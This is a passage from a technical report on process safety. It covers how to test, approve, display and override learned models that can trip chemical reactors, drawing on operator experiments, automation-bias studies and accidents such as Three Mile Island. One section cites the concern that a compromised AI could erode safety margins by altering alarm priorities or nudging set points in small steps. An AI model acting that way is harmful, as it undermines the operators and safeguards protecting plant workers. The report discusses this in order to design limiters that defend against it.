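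Both would count as false trips because the process was not in danger, but the cause of the first was far more serious than a week's lost production. The specialists missed that cause at a plant where such a trip was unusual enough that the manufacturer was called in. If a learned model caused two unexplained trips a year, staff would be even more likely to blame the model for the next one and restart.

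### How many tests would be enough?

If a model misses a fraction p of dangerous conditions, the chance that it passes n independent tests without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the true fraction is below p, a company needs enough tests to bring this chance down to 5%:

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), or roughly 3/p.

| Claim | Demands needed with no miss | Time at one real demand every ten years |
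|---|---|---|
| Misses fewer than 10% (SIL 1 begins) | 29 | 290 years |
| Misses fewer than 1% (SIL 2 begins) | 299 | 2,990 years |
| Misses fewer than 0.1% (SIL 3 begins) | 2,995 | 29,950 years |

If there is a single miss, the number of tests required rises from 299 to 473. Brandner and Lucia's recipe-based controllers broke no limits in 50 test batches, which by the same formula is consistent with a failure rate of up to 5.8%, or about one batch in 17.

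Engineers can approve a conventional trip without waiting 2,990 years because they have failure records from many similar valves and transmitters. Records from other plants are less useful for a learned model, whose errors depend on the plant and the data used to train it. Repeating the same test adds no information, since a model that has stopped learning normally gives the same answer to the same readings.

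A simulator could supply 2,995 varied demands overnight, but passing them all would support the 0.1% claim only for the kinds of upset that the simulator can produce. If 5% of real demands have causes that the simulator omits, and the model misses half of these, it misses at least 2.5% of real demands, however many simulated ones it passes. To claim less than 0.1%, the company would have to use engineering judgement to show that the simulator omits almost nothing, because the number of tests passed cannot prove this.

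Engineers can narrow the gap between simulated tests and the plant by replaying recorded upsets and by having someone who didn't build the model choose the test cases. They should also vary the simulator's assumptions, such as the heat transfer through the wall or a sensor's delay. If the model passes only when these assumptions match the values used in training, it is likely to fail on the plant.

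Running the model without letting it act tests it on the real process, including its noise and maintenance work. The Yokkaichi column's model made recommendations for six months before it moved any valves. Before letting a model trigger trips, the company could record and investigate each time it would have done so. But if it would have caused no false trips in T years, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/T a year, at 95% confidence. One year without a false trip rules out only rates above about three a year, and ruling out rates above one every ten years would take about 30 such years.

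A year of running the model without authority to act also has only about a 10% chance of including a real demand for a trip, so it provides almost no evidence about missed trips. The record from that year also doesn't include how the readings change after the model stops the feed.

### Approval after retraining

All this evidence applies to one version of the model on the plant as it was during the tests. Koelemij (2026), in *Why Protecting the AI Is Not the Same as Protecting the Process*, argues that one validation can't be enough, because operating conditions, data quality and model versions all change. He calls for periodic reassessment and for independent protection whose settings the AI is not permitted to change. This is the opinion of a consultant with more than 45 years in process automation, not a measured result, but the fouled jacket is an example of what he describes.

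Frequent retraining limits the evidence a company can gather on any one version of the model. If it retrains every year, it never has more than a year of records of a version running without authority to trip the plant. From those records alone, it could never show a false-trip rate below about three a year. If it doesn't retrain, the plant gradually drifts away from the data the model was trained on. For a trip, it would usually be better to retrain only when measured performance has fallen or the plant has changed, rather than on a fixed schedule.

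The company should keep the model fixed between approvals. Before a new version gets authority, engineers can rerun all the stored tests and run the new version silently alongside the old one. They should focus on the moments when the two disagree, because a few dozen disagreements are feasible to review, unlike a year of readings. They should also repeat these checks when the plant gets a new recipe, catalyst or transmitter, even if the model hasn't changed.

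Stored tests also stop being independent once engineers use them to improve the model. When the model fails a test, engineers will naturally add that case to the training data, and the next version will probably pass it. That pass shows that the correction worked, but not how the model handles an unfamiliar upset. To make the 1% claim again for the new version, the company would need another 299 demands that engineers had not used to build it.

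## What do operators do when a machine advises or acts during an upset?

Tests of a model on its own leave out the operator, who may catch the model's mistakes, miss them or add others. The fullest evidence from a chemical process comes from a simulated formaldehyde plant. In that simulation, AI advice helped people recover faster from two simpler faults but made no clear difference in the hardest one, an 18-minute cooling fault with an alarm flood. Evidence on machines that act instead of advising comes mainly from aviation experiments and from accidents.

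### Four control rooms, three faults

Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, recruited 92 volunteers with an average age of 25, most of them master's students in chemical engineering. They split the volunteers into four groups of 23, each with a different control room, and analyzed data from 87 of them.

| Group | Alarms sorted by priority | Procedures | AI advice | Participants analysed |
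|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | No | Paper | No | 22 |
| Prioritised alarms | Yes | Paper | No | 23 |
| On-screen procedures | Yes | Screen | No | 21 |
| AI advice | Yes | Screen | Yes | 21 |

The simulated plant makes formaldehyde from methanol and air. In the easiest scenario, automatic pressure control on the methanol tank failed, and participants had to set the flow of nitrogen into the tank by hand. In the next, the main nitrogen supply failed and the backup started slowly, so participants also had to slow the pump emptying the tank.

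Participants could not repair the cooling fault from the control room, so they had to call a supervisor, who sent a field operator, and then keep the reactor from overheating until the 18 minutes were up. They faced a flood of alarms throughout.

*Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that advised operators using a probability model, which engineers had built from physical equations and expert knowledge. The model compared the measurements with what the equipment should be doing, identified the likely fault and chose an action. If the action needed an exact number, a program trained by reinforcement learning supplied it. For the tank-pressure fault, the model gave a nitrogen flow of 4 to 7 cubic metres per hour, and the program narrowed this to 5.6. The system ignored any number outside the model's range, so the program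 could only refine the model's advice.

Participants saw the fault, its possible consequences and a short list of steps. The table compares the AI group with the group that had everything except the AI. A p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the AI had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

| Measure | Tank-pressure fault | Nitrogen supply fault | Cooling fault |
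|---|---|---|---|
| Time to first action | Faster (p < 0.001) | Faster (p < 0.001) | No clear difference (p = 0.153) |
| Recovery time | Faster (p < 0.001) | Faster (p < 0.001) | Not applicable |
| Overall performance | Better (p = 0.004) | Better (p < 0.001) | Not compared |
| Consequences for the plant | No difference (p = 1) | Better (p = 0.004) | No clear difference (p = 0.276) |
| Error rate | No difference (p = 1) | No difference (p = 1) | No clear difference (p = 0.176) |

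Amazu and colleagues graded overall performance by recovery time, so the better overall performance largely repeats the finding of faster recovery. They rated participants in the fastest quarter "optimal" and those in the slower half "poor". They counted an error when a participant failed to restore the tank pressure or let the reactor reach its very high temperature alarm. The AI made no significant difference to errors in any of the three scenarios, although it led to milder consequences when the nitrogen supply failed.

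Across the whole experiment, Amazu and colleagues also found no useful link between how quickly participants first acted and the errors they made. The best predictors were the number of alarms and which fault the participant faced. So a vendor that reports only faster reactions has not shown that operators will prevent more accidents.

### The cooling fault

Sorting the alarms by priority had a clearer effect than the AI did on how participants handled the cooling fault. Participants with prioritised alarms made fewer errors than the basic group (p = 0.034) and kept the reactor under control for longer (p = 0.002). The comparison between these two groups involved 31 tests, so one or two would be expected to fall below 0.05 by chance. The result for time under control makes chance a less likely explanation, though the two measures overlap.

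The AI group also had prioritised alarms, so the experiment measured only what the AI added to them, not whether prioritised alarms work better than AI advice. It was also too small to rule out a useful effect. If 14 of 21 participants failed without the AI, for example, failures would have to fall to about six with it for the difference to be significant.

Amazu and colleagues also fitted two statistical models to the results to estimate each group's chance of success. For the cooling fault, the models gave conflicting results about the AI.

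| Estimated chance of success, cooling fault | Basic | Prioritised alarms | On-screen procedures | AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network | 22% | 52% | 36% | 31% |
| Logistic regression | 31% | 38% | 43% | 45% |

The regression seems to treat the groups as the numbers one to four and fit a single coefficient to them. This assumes that each added kind of support shifts the odds in the same direction, so a steady rise across the groups is almost built in. The Bayesian network can show a reversal, but each participant makes up about five percent of a group, so a few lucky or unlucky runs could change the order. Neither ranking is good evidence about the AI, but both models predict that more than half of the participants with AI advice would fail.

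The AI's advice helped in the tank scenarios because a short series of correct actions solves the problem, and the AI could name them early. It did not help with the reactor's cooling fault. The AI's initial recommendation did not work, and participants then had to keep adjusting the cooling while new alarms arrived and the advice gave them more to read. *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, a preprint from the same project (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024), reports that participants found it hard to follow the suggested values precisely during the alarm flood.

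### Workload and situation awareness

Mietkiewicz and colleagues also compared people with and without the AI, as did Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) in *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, the published version of the preprint. Both papers almost certainly describe the same people as the main experiment, so all of this should count as one experiment. The simulator, the faults and the two kinds of control room are the same, the research teams overlap, and the two smaller papers give the same ethics approval number. The head counts differ slightly: Mietkiewicz and colleagues report 48 volunteers, while Abbas and colleagues report 47 but describe groups of 23 and 25.

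The smaller papers add measurements of workload and of situation awareness, which means knowing what the process is doing, why, and what it will do next. To measure awareness, the researchers asked participants during each run about the state of the plant and what would happen next. After each run, participants also rated their own awareness on a questionnaire.

Mietkiewicz and colleagues found that the AI group scored significantly lower on the questions during the run, but not on the questionnaire afterwards. They suggest that participants relied on the AI's advice, whereas people who worked through the full procedure took longer and understood the situation better. Eye-tracking results from Abbas and colleagues fit this explanation, since people with the AI looked mostly at its suggestions and less at the procedures. If the explanation is right, operators may also not notice that they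 have lost track of the plant, since participants' own ratings barely changed.

The lower score warrants caution. Abbas and colleagues found that participants with more alarms tended to score higher on the questions asked during the run. The AI group had fewer alarms in the two tank scenarios, so it may have scored lower partly because less was happening. When Amazu and colleagues added the awareness measures to their regression, the questionnaire was the strongest predictor of errors, while the questions asked during the run dropped out. But participants filled in the questionnaire after they knew how the run had gone, which would make it look like a better predictor than it is. The experiment gives some reason to worry about awareness, but it doesn't show that reduced awareness caused failures.

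The evidence for lower workload is weaker than the papers' abstracts suggest. Participants rated six aspects of workload, including mental demand, time pressure and effort. Mietkiewicz and colleagues found a significant difference only in frustration, which was lower with the AI, and none in the overall index. Average heart rate was also lower with the AI, but the difference was only borderline significant. Abbas and colleagues base their report of lower workload with the AI on a chart of group averages.

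That chart combines all three scenarios, which explains why the pooled results look better than the separate ones. Abbas and colleagues rescaled each measure from 0 to 1 within each scenario, then averaged the three values for each person. If the AI halved a rescaled time from 0.6 to 0.3 in both tank scenarios but left it at 0.6 for the cooling fault, the average would fall from 0.6 to 0.4. A reader could easily assume that this one-third improvement applied to the cooling emergency as well.

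The preprint and the published paper also contradict each other and themselves. In the preprint's results section, the group without AI performed better overall, but in its discussion and in the published paper, the group with AI did. According to both abstracts, situation awareness increased, but the results in both papers show that it fell. It is safer to rely on the main experiment's results for each scenario than on either summary.

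### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave reasons to expect this kind of trouble in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an essay that draws largely on process control. Designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave the rest to the operator. The operator must watch the automatic system and take over when it fails, and both are hard for people to do well.

Watching is hard because people cannot keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour if almost nothing happens. Taking over is even harder because the operator has to step in when the process is behaving abnormally, which takes more skill than normal running, and the automation has removed the daily practice that maintained that skill. Operators also need an up-to-date picture of the process. Bainbridge mentions operators who came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift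 to get a feel for what the plant was doing, but someone called to the overcooled reactor at 120 °C would have eight minutes in total.

Her essay also anticipates a problem with learned models. If a company gives a decision to a computer because the computer can weigh more factors faster, the operator cannot check that decision as it happens and can only judge whether the outcome looks acceptable. Even that judgement is difficult when a learned detector stops the feed because of a combination of readings that are each normal on their own.

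Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it until the controller reaches its limit. With the fouled jacket in the invented reactor, the main temperature trend would look normal while the spare cooling capacity shrank.

Bainbridge recommended regular periods of manual control or practice on a simulator, but pointed out that simulators can't cover faults nobody has thought of. Her last irony is that the most reliable automatic systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

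#### Testing the argument

*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined 18 experiments to test the trade-off in giving automation more of the work. With more automation, people performed better while it worked and tended to report less workload, but they performed worse when it failed and had lower situation awareness. These losses were most likely once the automation went beyond analysing information and began to choose the action.

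A learned model could point out that the stirrer load and the jacket temperature do not fit together and leave the rest to the operator, or it could recommend stopping the feed. The AI in the formaldehyde plant recommended actions, and the results partly match the pattern. Participants recovered faster from simpler faults but scored lower on one measure of awareness. However, Abbas and colleagues treated the trained program's suggestions as the ideal response, so the experiment did not test how people cope when the advice is wrong.

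Professional operators may be less affected. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), did not find the predicted trade-off among licensed nuclear operators in a realistic plant simulator. Many of the earlier experiments used simpler tasks and people with a few hours of training, so it would be a mistake to apply their numbers directly to a control room. It would also be a mistake to assume that experience solves the problem.

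Evidence on loss of skill comes mostly from other professions. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' hand-flying had held up fairly well despite little practice. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without the map display and recognising a failed instrument. The equivalent for a plant operator would be struggling to work out which valve to close, while still remembering how to close it.

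Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*). In the three months before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of examinations. In the three months after, the rate was 22.4% in examinations done without the AI. The study was not randomised, and the patients or the workload may also have changed. If the AI caused the drop, some skill can fade within months.

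Chemical companies could check for the same effect. An operator hired at Yokkaichi since the model began controlling the distillation column may never have run the column by hand for long, and the published accounts include no test of how well operators take over from the model.

### Relying too much or too little

Over-reliance means following an automatic system, or waiting for it to signal, when other available evidence should have led the operator to act differently. Under-reliance means ignoring or stopping the system when it is right and the operator has good reason to follow it. How often operators agree with the system is not enough alone to identify either one, because someone who accepts every recommendation from a nearly perfect system may be relying on it sensibly.

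Researchers therefore need to know how well people do alone. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* measured this by having participants judge from the length of bars in a picture whether products were faulty, first without help and then with an alarm system. The system was more sensitive for some participants than for others. Comparing each person's own accuracy with the system's shows how much they ought to rely on it.

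*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports an experiment on two kinds of over-reliance on automation. Students monitored gauges in a simulated flight, some with an automatic aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to announce an event, students who had it responded only 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students followed the recommendation 65% of the time, although the gauges contradicted it.

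Professionals make the same mistake. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation Bias*, gave airline pilots a false engine-fire warning in a simulator while the other engine indications stayed normal. All the pilots who received it shut down the engine, and about two-thirds later remembered at least one other sign of fire that had not been there. Operators would be in a similar position if a learned model recommended a trip while the temperatures looked normal. The result suggests that some would agree and later recall supporting evidence that had not been there.

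Wrong advice misleads people less often when they have time and commit to an answer first. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2014), in *Automation bias*, asked 26 British family doctors to choose prescriptions for 20 invented patients, then showed them computer advice that was sometimes wrong. The doctors changed a correct choice to an incorrect one in 5.2% of cases and an incorrect choice to a correct one in 13.1%, so the advice helped overall.

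Under-reliance is harder to measure outside a laboratory. Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2006), in *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed studies in which clinicians dismissed 49% to 96% of alerts. Many of those alerts were irrelevant to the patient, so dismissing them was reasonable. A company that counts how often operators cancel a learned model's actions will have the same difficulty, especially if the operators already distrust the model because of false trips. It has to investigate each case to find out whether the cancellation was justified.

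Relying on the model too much or too little undermines the argument for asking the operator's consent. The table extends the earlier consent calculation, in which half of all warnings are right, to operators with each habit. The limit in the last column is the share of wrong actions the operator stops divided by the share of right actions they fail to approve.

| Operator (illustrative) | Wrong actions stopped | Right actions not approved | Consent is worth requiring if a missed action costs less than |
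|---|---|---|---|
| Judges well | 90% | 10% | 9 times a wrong one |
| Approves almost everything | 5% | 5% | The same as a wrong one |
| Refuses almost everything | 95% | 95% | The same as a wrong one |

Requiring an operator's consent adds little but delay if the operator approves 95% of the model's requests without telling good from bad, and it effectively switches the model off if the operator refuses 95% of them. Because a missed emergency usually does more harm than an unnecessary stop, requiring consent would rarely be worthwhile in either case. The company would need to measure how well its operators tell right warnings from wrong ones, which agreement rates alone cannot show.

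### Three Mile Island

*The Need for Change* (1979), by the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, describes how operators at the Pennsylvania nuclear plant cut back automatic emergency cooling that the reactor needed. The chemistry differs from that of a batch reactor, but chemical plant operators face the same decision about whether to override automatic cooling.

Early on 28 March 1979, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant stopped. The reactor shut itself down within seconds, as designed, but its fuel kept producing heat. A relief valve opened to release pressure and then stuck open. Its light on the control panel went out anyway, because the light showed only whether the valve had the power that held it open. The operators believed the valve had closed, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two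 hours.

About two minutes into the accident, the falling pressure automatically started the emergency pumps, which pushed about 1,000 gallons of water a minute into the system. The operators saw the water level rising in the pressuriser, a tank, connected to the reactor, that keeps a cushion of steam above the water to control the pressure. Their training had stressed that the tank must never fill completely, since the plant would then lose that cushion. About two and a half minutes after the pumps started, the operators shut one down and throttled the other to less than 100 gallons a minute.

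The level was misleading because steam was forming inside the reactor system and pushing water up into the pressuriser, so the gauge rose while the total amount of water fell. The operators had applied a sensible rule to a situation it did not cover, and much of the core melted. The Commission concluded that the accident would have been relatively insignificant if staff had left the emergency cooling running in the early stages of the accident.

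Operators had made the same mistake at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in September 1977. A relief valve stuck open there too, the pressuriser level rose, and staff interfered with the emergency pumps. Little harm followed because the reactor was at only 9% power and someone closed off the valve after about 20 minutes. The operators at Three Mile Island did not receive the warning. Two crews made the same error within two years, which suggests that training and instruments were more to blame than the people on shift.

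The accident is a strong argument against letting operators cancel emergency cooling based on one reading, but a weaker one for trusting a learned model in their place. A model that treated the panel light as an indication of the valve's position could have made the same error, and one trained without any examples of stuck-open valves might have learned that a high level means plenty of water. Other measurements contradicted the operators' view, including the falling pressure and the high temperature in the pipe beyond the relief valve. A fixed rule based on those measurements could have kept the pumps running.

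### Milford Haven

At the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, staff kept a unit running when they should have shut it down. On the morning of 24 July 1994, a lightning storm disturbed the refinery, and most of the other units stopped. According to HSE's investigation, published in 1997, a valve at the outlet of a distillation column was shut while the control system showed it as open. Liquid built up in the column and eventually escaped through the relief system, overfilled a drum on the way to the flare and broke a corroded pipe.

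About 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded roughly five hours after the upset began. Twenty-six people had minor injuries, and the damage cost around £48 million.

In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, the two operators received 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. If reading and acknowledging each alarm took five seconds, this would have taken up all of both operators' time, leaving none to find the cause. HSE also found that too many alarms had a high priority and that the screens gave no useful overview of the process. An operator may have a one in ten chance of missing an alarm in a well-designed system, but that figure does not apply to conditions like these.

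Comparing the flow into the column with the flow out of it would have exposed the problem hours earlier, and that comparison needs no learned model. A model might still have helped by picking out the mismatch from hundreds of alarms, but the operators might not have noticed one more message. In the formaldehyde experiment, advice made no clear difference once alarms were flooding in. That is a reason to let the system stop the feed by itself if the plant can tolerate a stop.

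The two accidents support different conclusions about how much authority operators should have, and neither can settle the question. Investigators write long reports when people make things worse, but often write none when an operator stops a bad automatic action and the plant keeps running.

### Overriding a learned trip

No experiment described here tests how operators decide whether to stop a trip or emergency cooling that a learned model has started. In the formaldehyde plant experiment, the AI's advice had no effect on the plant unless participants acted on it. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* describes an experiment in a replica of an electricity control room, for which researchers sought people with substantial control-room experience. It is more realistic in that respect, but it also tests recommendations, and each participant worked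 alone.

Stopping an action is a different task from accepting advice. The process is already changing, so the readings that led to the trip may disappear before the operator can check them. The operator must also consider what happens if the action stops halfway, for instance with the reactor cold and the feed about to restart. The blame may also feel different, because ignoring bad advice is not unusual, while cancelling a trip is a deliberate decision that the company will examine if anything goes wrong. The Yokkaichi operators who asked before stopping the model may have had some of these concerns.

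Abbas and colleagues propose software that could take control as well as advise. They trained a model on the plant's data and the participants' actions to predict who would fail during the alarm flood, and report 95.8% accuracy. If the model predicted a failure, the software would offer to take control, and would do so only if the operator confirmed. The operator would formally remain in charge, but would have to judge the request just when the model predicted they would fail. No participant in the experiment had to answer such a request.

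A direct test would use experienced operators and a simulator in which the model trips the process by itself. Some trips would have to be genuine, but most would have to be false, as they would be on a real plant. Researchers would record which trips the operators cancelled, how long they took and what happened to the reactor afterwards.

Such a study would need many operators. Suppose operators wrongly cancel 30% of genuine trips, and researchers want to know whether better training cuts this to 10%. If each operator faces one genuine trip, the researchers would need about 60 operators in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. Few plants employ that many, so several companies would have to take part. Giving each operator several genuine trips would reduce the number of operators needed, but after the second or third, operators would expect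 trips in a way they would not on a real night shift.

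## How should operators be informed, and what should they be able to override?

Either a learned model or the operator who cancels its action may be mistaken. For the plant to withstand either mistake, engineers have to decide which equipment the model can act on before they design the operator's display and controls.

### What the model can reach

The safety instrumented system has to trip the reactor at its fixed limits whatever the model does, so the model should have no way to write to it. Koelemij would also forbid AI from suppressing a safety function or bypassing a safeguard. He lists altered alarm priorities among the ways a compromised AI could reduce a plant's safety margin without causing a trip. A model that sorts alarms for the operator should therefore leave safety alarms at the priorities engineers assigned.

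The model can work from copies of plant measurements. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance from the US cybersecurity agency and eight partners, recommends pushing data out of the control network to the AI instead of giving the AI standing access. This suits a model that only advises, but one that moves valves needs a connection back into that network, and the company has to protect that connection.

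Copied readings have the same errors as the originals, so the model adds more protection if it relies mainly on instruments that the trip does not use, such as those measuring coolant flow, jacket outlet temperature and stirrer torque.

#### A limiter on the commands

A limiter is a short program of fixed rules between the model and the valves. It checks each command and passes it, trims it or rejects it. The model at Yokkaichi worked within limits of this kind. For the invented reactor, the rules might be:

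- The model can close the feed valve but not open it.
- Any command for extra cooling also shuts the feed valve.
- Cooling on the model's command stops at a floor of 70 °C, measured by a transmitter that the model does not use.
- The jacket cools no faster than the vessel's lining can stand.
- The model cannot start the stirrer or turn on the steam.

The floor limits the damage if the feed valve sticks open. The earlier false trip to 60 °C with the feed running left an accumulation of 40% and a worst case of 120 °C. At 70 °C the rate constant is 45% of its normal value instead of a fifth, so the accumulation reaches only about 21.5% by the end of the feed. The worst case is then

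70 + 0.215 × 150 = 102 °C.

The time to maximum rate is about 32 minutes at 102 °C, compared with eight at 120 °C. Bridges' limit is half of the 32 minutes, or 16, so the operator's 13-minute response falls within it even though the valve has failed.

A limiter that checks commands one at a time can miss harm that builds up slowly. Koelemij describes set points that move in small, plausible steps until little margin remains. The limiter should also cap the total departure from the approved recipe over a whole batch.

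#### If the model stops

A server will eventually fail or a data link will freeze. CISA recommends that any process an AI helps to run should be able to revert to conventional automation or manual control. It also advises companies to set the performance thresholds that trigger the switch.

If the model stops, holding its last command is a poor fallback, because a coolant valve left open will keep cooling the reactor. In the invented reactor, the conventional controller could take over and hold the current temperature, and an alarm would show that the model had stopped. If the feed was shut, it would stay shut until the operator reopened it. The limiter also has to detect a link that keeps repeating old values, for instance by checking that the time stamps on the model's inputs keep advancing.

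The plant must be able to run for a while with the model out of service. If every model failure shut the reactor down, server faults would cause more false trips.

### The screen before, during and after an action

Suppose the model has already stopped the feed and begun mild cooling, and now predicts an upset that calls for a full shutdown. The operator's screen might show the following.

| Information (illustrative) | Before the shutdown | During it | Afterwards |
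|---|---|---|---|
| Action | Full shutdown in 10 min 20 s unless cancelled | Coolant valve fully open for 3 min | Model shut the reactor down at 02:41 |
| Measurements behind it | Jacket outlet 3 K warmer than usual, stirrer torque 20% low, reactor temperature normal | The same three, live | The same three, saved from the moment of the decision |
| Expected course | Temperature with and without the shutdown | Expected curve, with the measured one over it | How long the mixture can safely stand |
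| How to stop it | Cancel button, and what will stay shut after cancelling | Steps for a safe reversal | Conditions for a reset |
| State of the plant | 76 °C, feed shut, accumulation 10%, worst case 91 °C | The same figures, updated | Measured positions of valves, stirrer speed and torque, coolant flow |

Most control rooms already show the current temperature. The worst-case temperature matters as much, since overcooling lowers the current temperature but can raise the worst case by letting unreacted material accumulate. The system can estimate this accumulation from the amount fed and the heat released so far. It should label the figure as an estimate, since an error in the coolant flow measurement would distort it.

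The valve positions should come from sensors on the valves, unlike the misleading panel light at Three Mile Island.

If the learned model generates the two predicted curves, they will repeat any mistake that led it to call for a shutdown. Calculating them from the heat balance instead would give the operator a separate check on the model's conclusion. Both curves should appear as ranges, because a single line suggests more certainty than either method can provide.

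#### Lessons from the formaldehyde simulator

*Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) reports that participants in the formaldehyde-plant experiment who could not tell whether an action had worked often assumed it had failed and tried something else, sometimes the wrong thing. Some procedures also gave no exact waiting time, which tempted participants to act again at once. In the invented reactor, fresh coolant takes about five minutes to have an effect. The screen should show this delay, because otherwise an operator who sees no change after two minutes may reverse an action that is working.

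Several participants did not notice the AI's suggestions straight away, and many forgot to press the button that acknowledged them. Others tried to follow the AI and the on-screen procedure together, thought the two conflicted, and stopped using the AI. The AI's messages should therefore use the same equipment names, units and order of steps as the written procedure. Amazu and colleagues recommend matching even the number of decimal places.

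Two participants pressed the emergency shutdown button by mistake. After the first mistake, the researchers changed the button's colour to blue. The button for closing a window was also blue, and the second participant shut down the plant while trying to close a window. The researchers advise keeping emergency buttons away from navigation buttons and making them look different. This advice rests on observations from a simulator, not measured comparisons of designs, but it is easy to follow.

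The nuclear industry already has written guidance on much of this. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission checks control rooms against its *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines*. In *Guidance for Human-system Interfaces to Automatic Systems*, O'Hara, Higgins and colleagues argue that reviewers need specific guidance on how operators interact with automation, which now does everything from detecting a fault to carrying out the response. A chemical company could use both documents as checklists.

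### How much explanation can an operator use?

An operator reading at an ordinary speed of about 240 words a minute needs half a minute to read a 120-word explanation. An 11-minute veto window leaves enough time for that, but at Milford Haven's alarm rate, a dozen new alarms would arrive while the operator was reading.

The first screen should show the action in one line, along with the two or three measurements that contributed most to it. The operator can open a longer explanation if there is time. Measurements are easier to check than an argument. For example, if stirrer torque is shown as 20% low, the operator can look at the motor current or ask a colleague to listen to the gearbox.

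Software can rank the measurements by how much each one raised the model's score. The ranking describes the model's calculation and does not identify a cause in the plant. Low torque, for example, could mean a lost blade, thinner liquid or a faulty sensor. CISA calls it an open question whether current explanation techniques are good enough for industrial control. It also warns that language models can generate plausible but false information, so it is safer to produce the message from a fixed template filled with measured values.

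Amazu and colleagues suggest hiding an AI's advice until the operator asks for it, so that operators use their own judgement first, but they did not test this. It could work for advice on routine adjustments, and the family doctors who chose a prescription before seeing the computer's advice were seldom misled by it. Advice about a pending shutdown can't stay hidden until someone asks for it, but the screen could still place the measurements above the model's diagnosis so the operator can form a view before reading it.

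The company also has to decide whether to show operators how often the model is right. In the earlier example, only about one trip in 21 was for a real hazard. An operator who sees that figure beside a countdown may cancel the trip by reflex, even when the odds justify it. Operators should learn the figure and the reason for it in training, where there is time to explain both.

### Different overrides need different rules

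Cancelling one action leaves the rest of the model's protection in place, while a bypass removes all of it for hours, so the company should give them separate buttons and separate permissions. A possible set of rules for the invented reactor follows.

| Human action (illustrative) | Who may do it | How long it lasts | What the log records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel a pending action | The operator alone | 30 minutes, or until the model's score rises further | Measurements on the screen, time taken to answer, reason |
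| Reverse an action under way | The operator, with the shift supervisor before the feed restarts | Until the batch is back at its normal step | Temperature and accumulation at each step |
| Take manual control | The operator alone, at any time | Until the operator hands control back | Each valve movement, under the operator's name |
| Bypass the model | The shift supervisor, at the operator's request | One shift, unless renewed | Reason, substitute protection, renewals |
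| Bypass a fixed-limit trip | The plant manager and a safety engineer, in writing | The length of one stated job | The same, plus the test that showed the trip was working again |
| Reset after a trip | The operator, with the supervisor if the cause is unknown | Not applicable | Cause, or the checks that failed to find one |

An operator with ten minutes to decide should not spend that time typing. The log can save the measurements automatically, and the operator can add the reason for the decision once the reactor is stable.

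Reversing an action by simply running it backwards can be unsafe. The mistake at the British dye factory was restarting the feed in a cold reactor. After a false trip in the invented reactor, the operator would keep the feed shut, warm the mixture slowly to 80 °C and reopen the feed only once the accumulation was back to 10% or less. With the feed off, the accumulation halves in about 46 minutes at 70 °C but would take almost 1 hour 50 minutes at 60 °C, which is another reason for the temperature floor.

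When an operator takes manual control, limits meant only for the model should no longer apply. Interlocks that protect the reactor regardless of who is controlling it, such as the one that shuts off the feed when the stirrer is off, should stay active.

Permission to bypass the model can be easier to get than permission to bypass a trip, because the trip still works while the model is bypassed. This holds only if the company did not count on the model's protection when it calculated the plant's risk. If it did, someone has to replace that protection, perhaps by running the reactor at a lower feed rate. The bypass should end automatically, after a warning. Without the warning, the model could come back on during a repair and trigger a trip in response to the technician's test signals.

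Deciding when to reset is harder after a learned model trips the plant than after a conventional trip. Restarting after an unexplained trip, as Petro Rabigh did, can leave the real cause in place. But nobody may ever find out why a learned model tripped, and a company can't keep a plant down indefinitely while it looks for the reason. A reasonable compromise would be a fixed list of checks covering a laboratory sample, the instruments and the control network. If the checks find no fault, the company may restart the plant and log the trip as unexplained. After a second unexplained trip, it could suspend the model's authority until engineers have reviewed both.

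### Bypassed interlocks at Bayer CropScience

The Bayer plant in Institute, West Virginia, made the insecticide methomyl. Some methomyl remained in the waste solvent, and a 4,500-gallon vessel called the residue treater broke it down so the plant could burn the solvent as fuel. The decomposition gives off heat. According to the CSB's *Pesticide Chemical Runaway Reaction Pressure Vessel Explosion* (2011), operators were supposed to partly fill the vessel with clean solvent, heat it to 135 °C and only then open the feed. The methomyl would then decompose as it arrived instead of accumulating. Interlocks kept the feed valve shut until the vessel was hot enough, its pressure was acceptable and the liquid was circulating.

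The heater was too weak to bring the solvent to the temperature the interlock required. Operators told CSB that it reached only about 130 °C, so during start-ups some of them bypassed the interlock when the solvent was 5 to 10 degrees short and let the reaction supply the remaining heat. Operators did not have the interlock's password, but supervisors commonly left themselves logged in so that operators could bypass troublesome safety functions.

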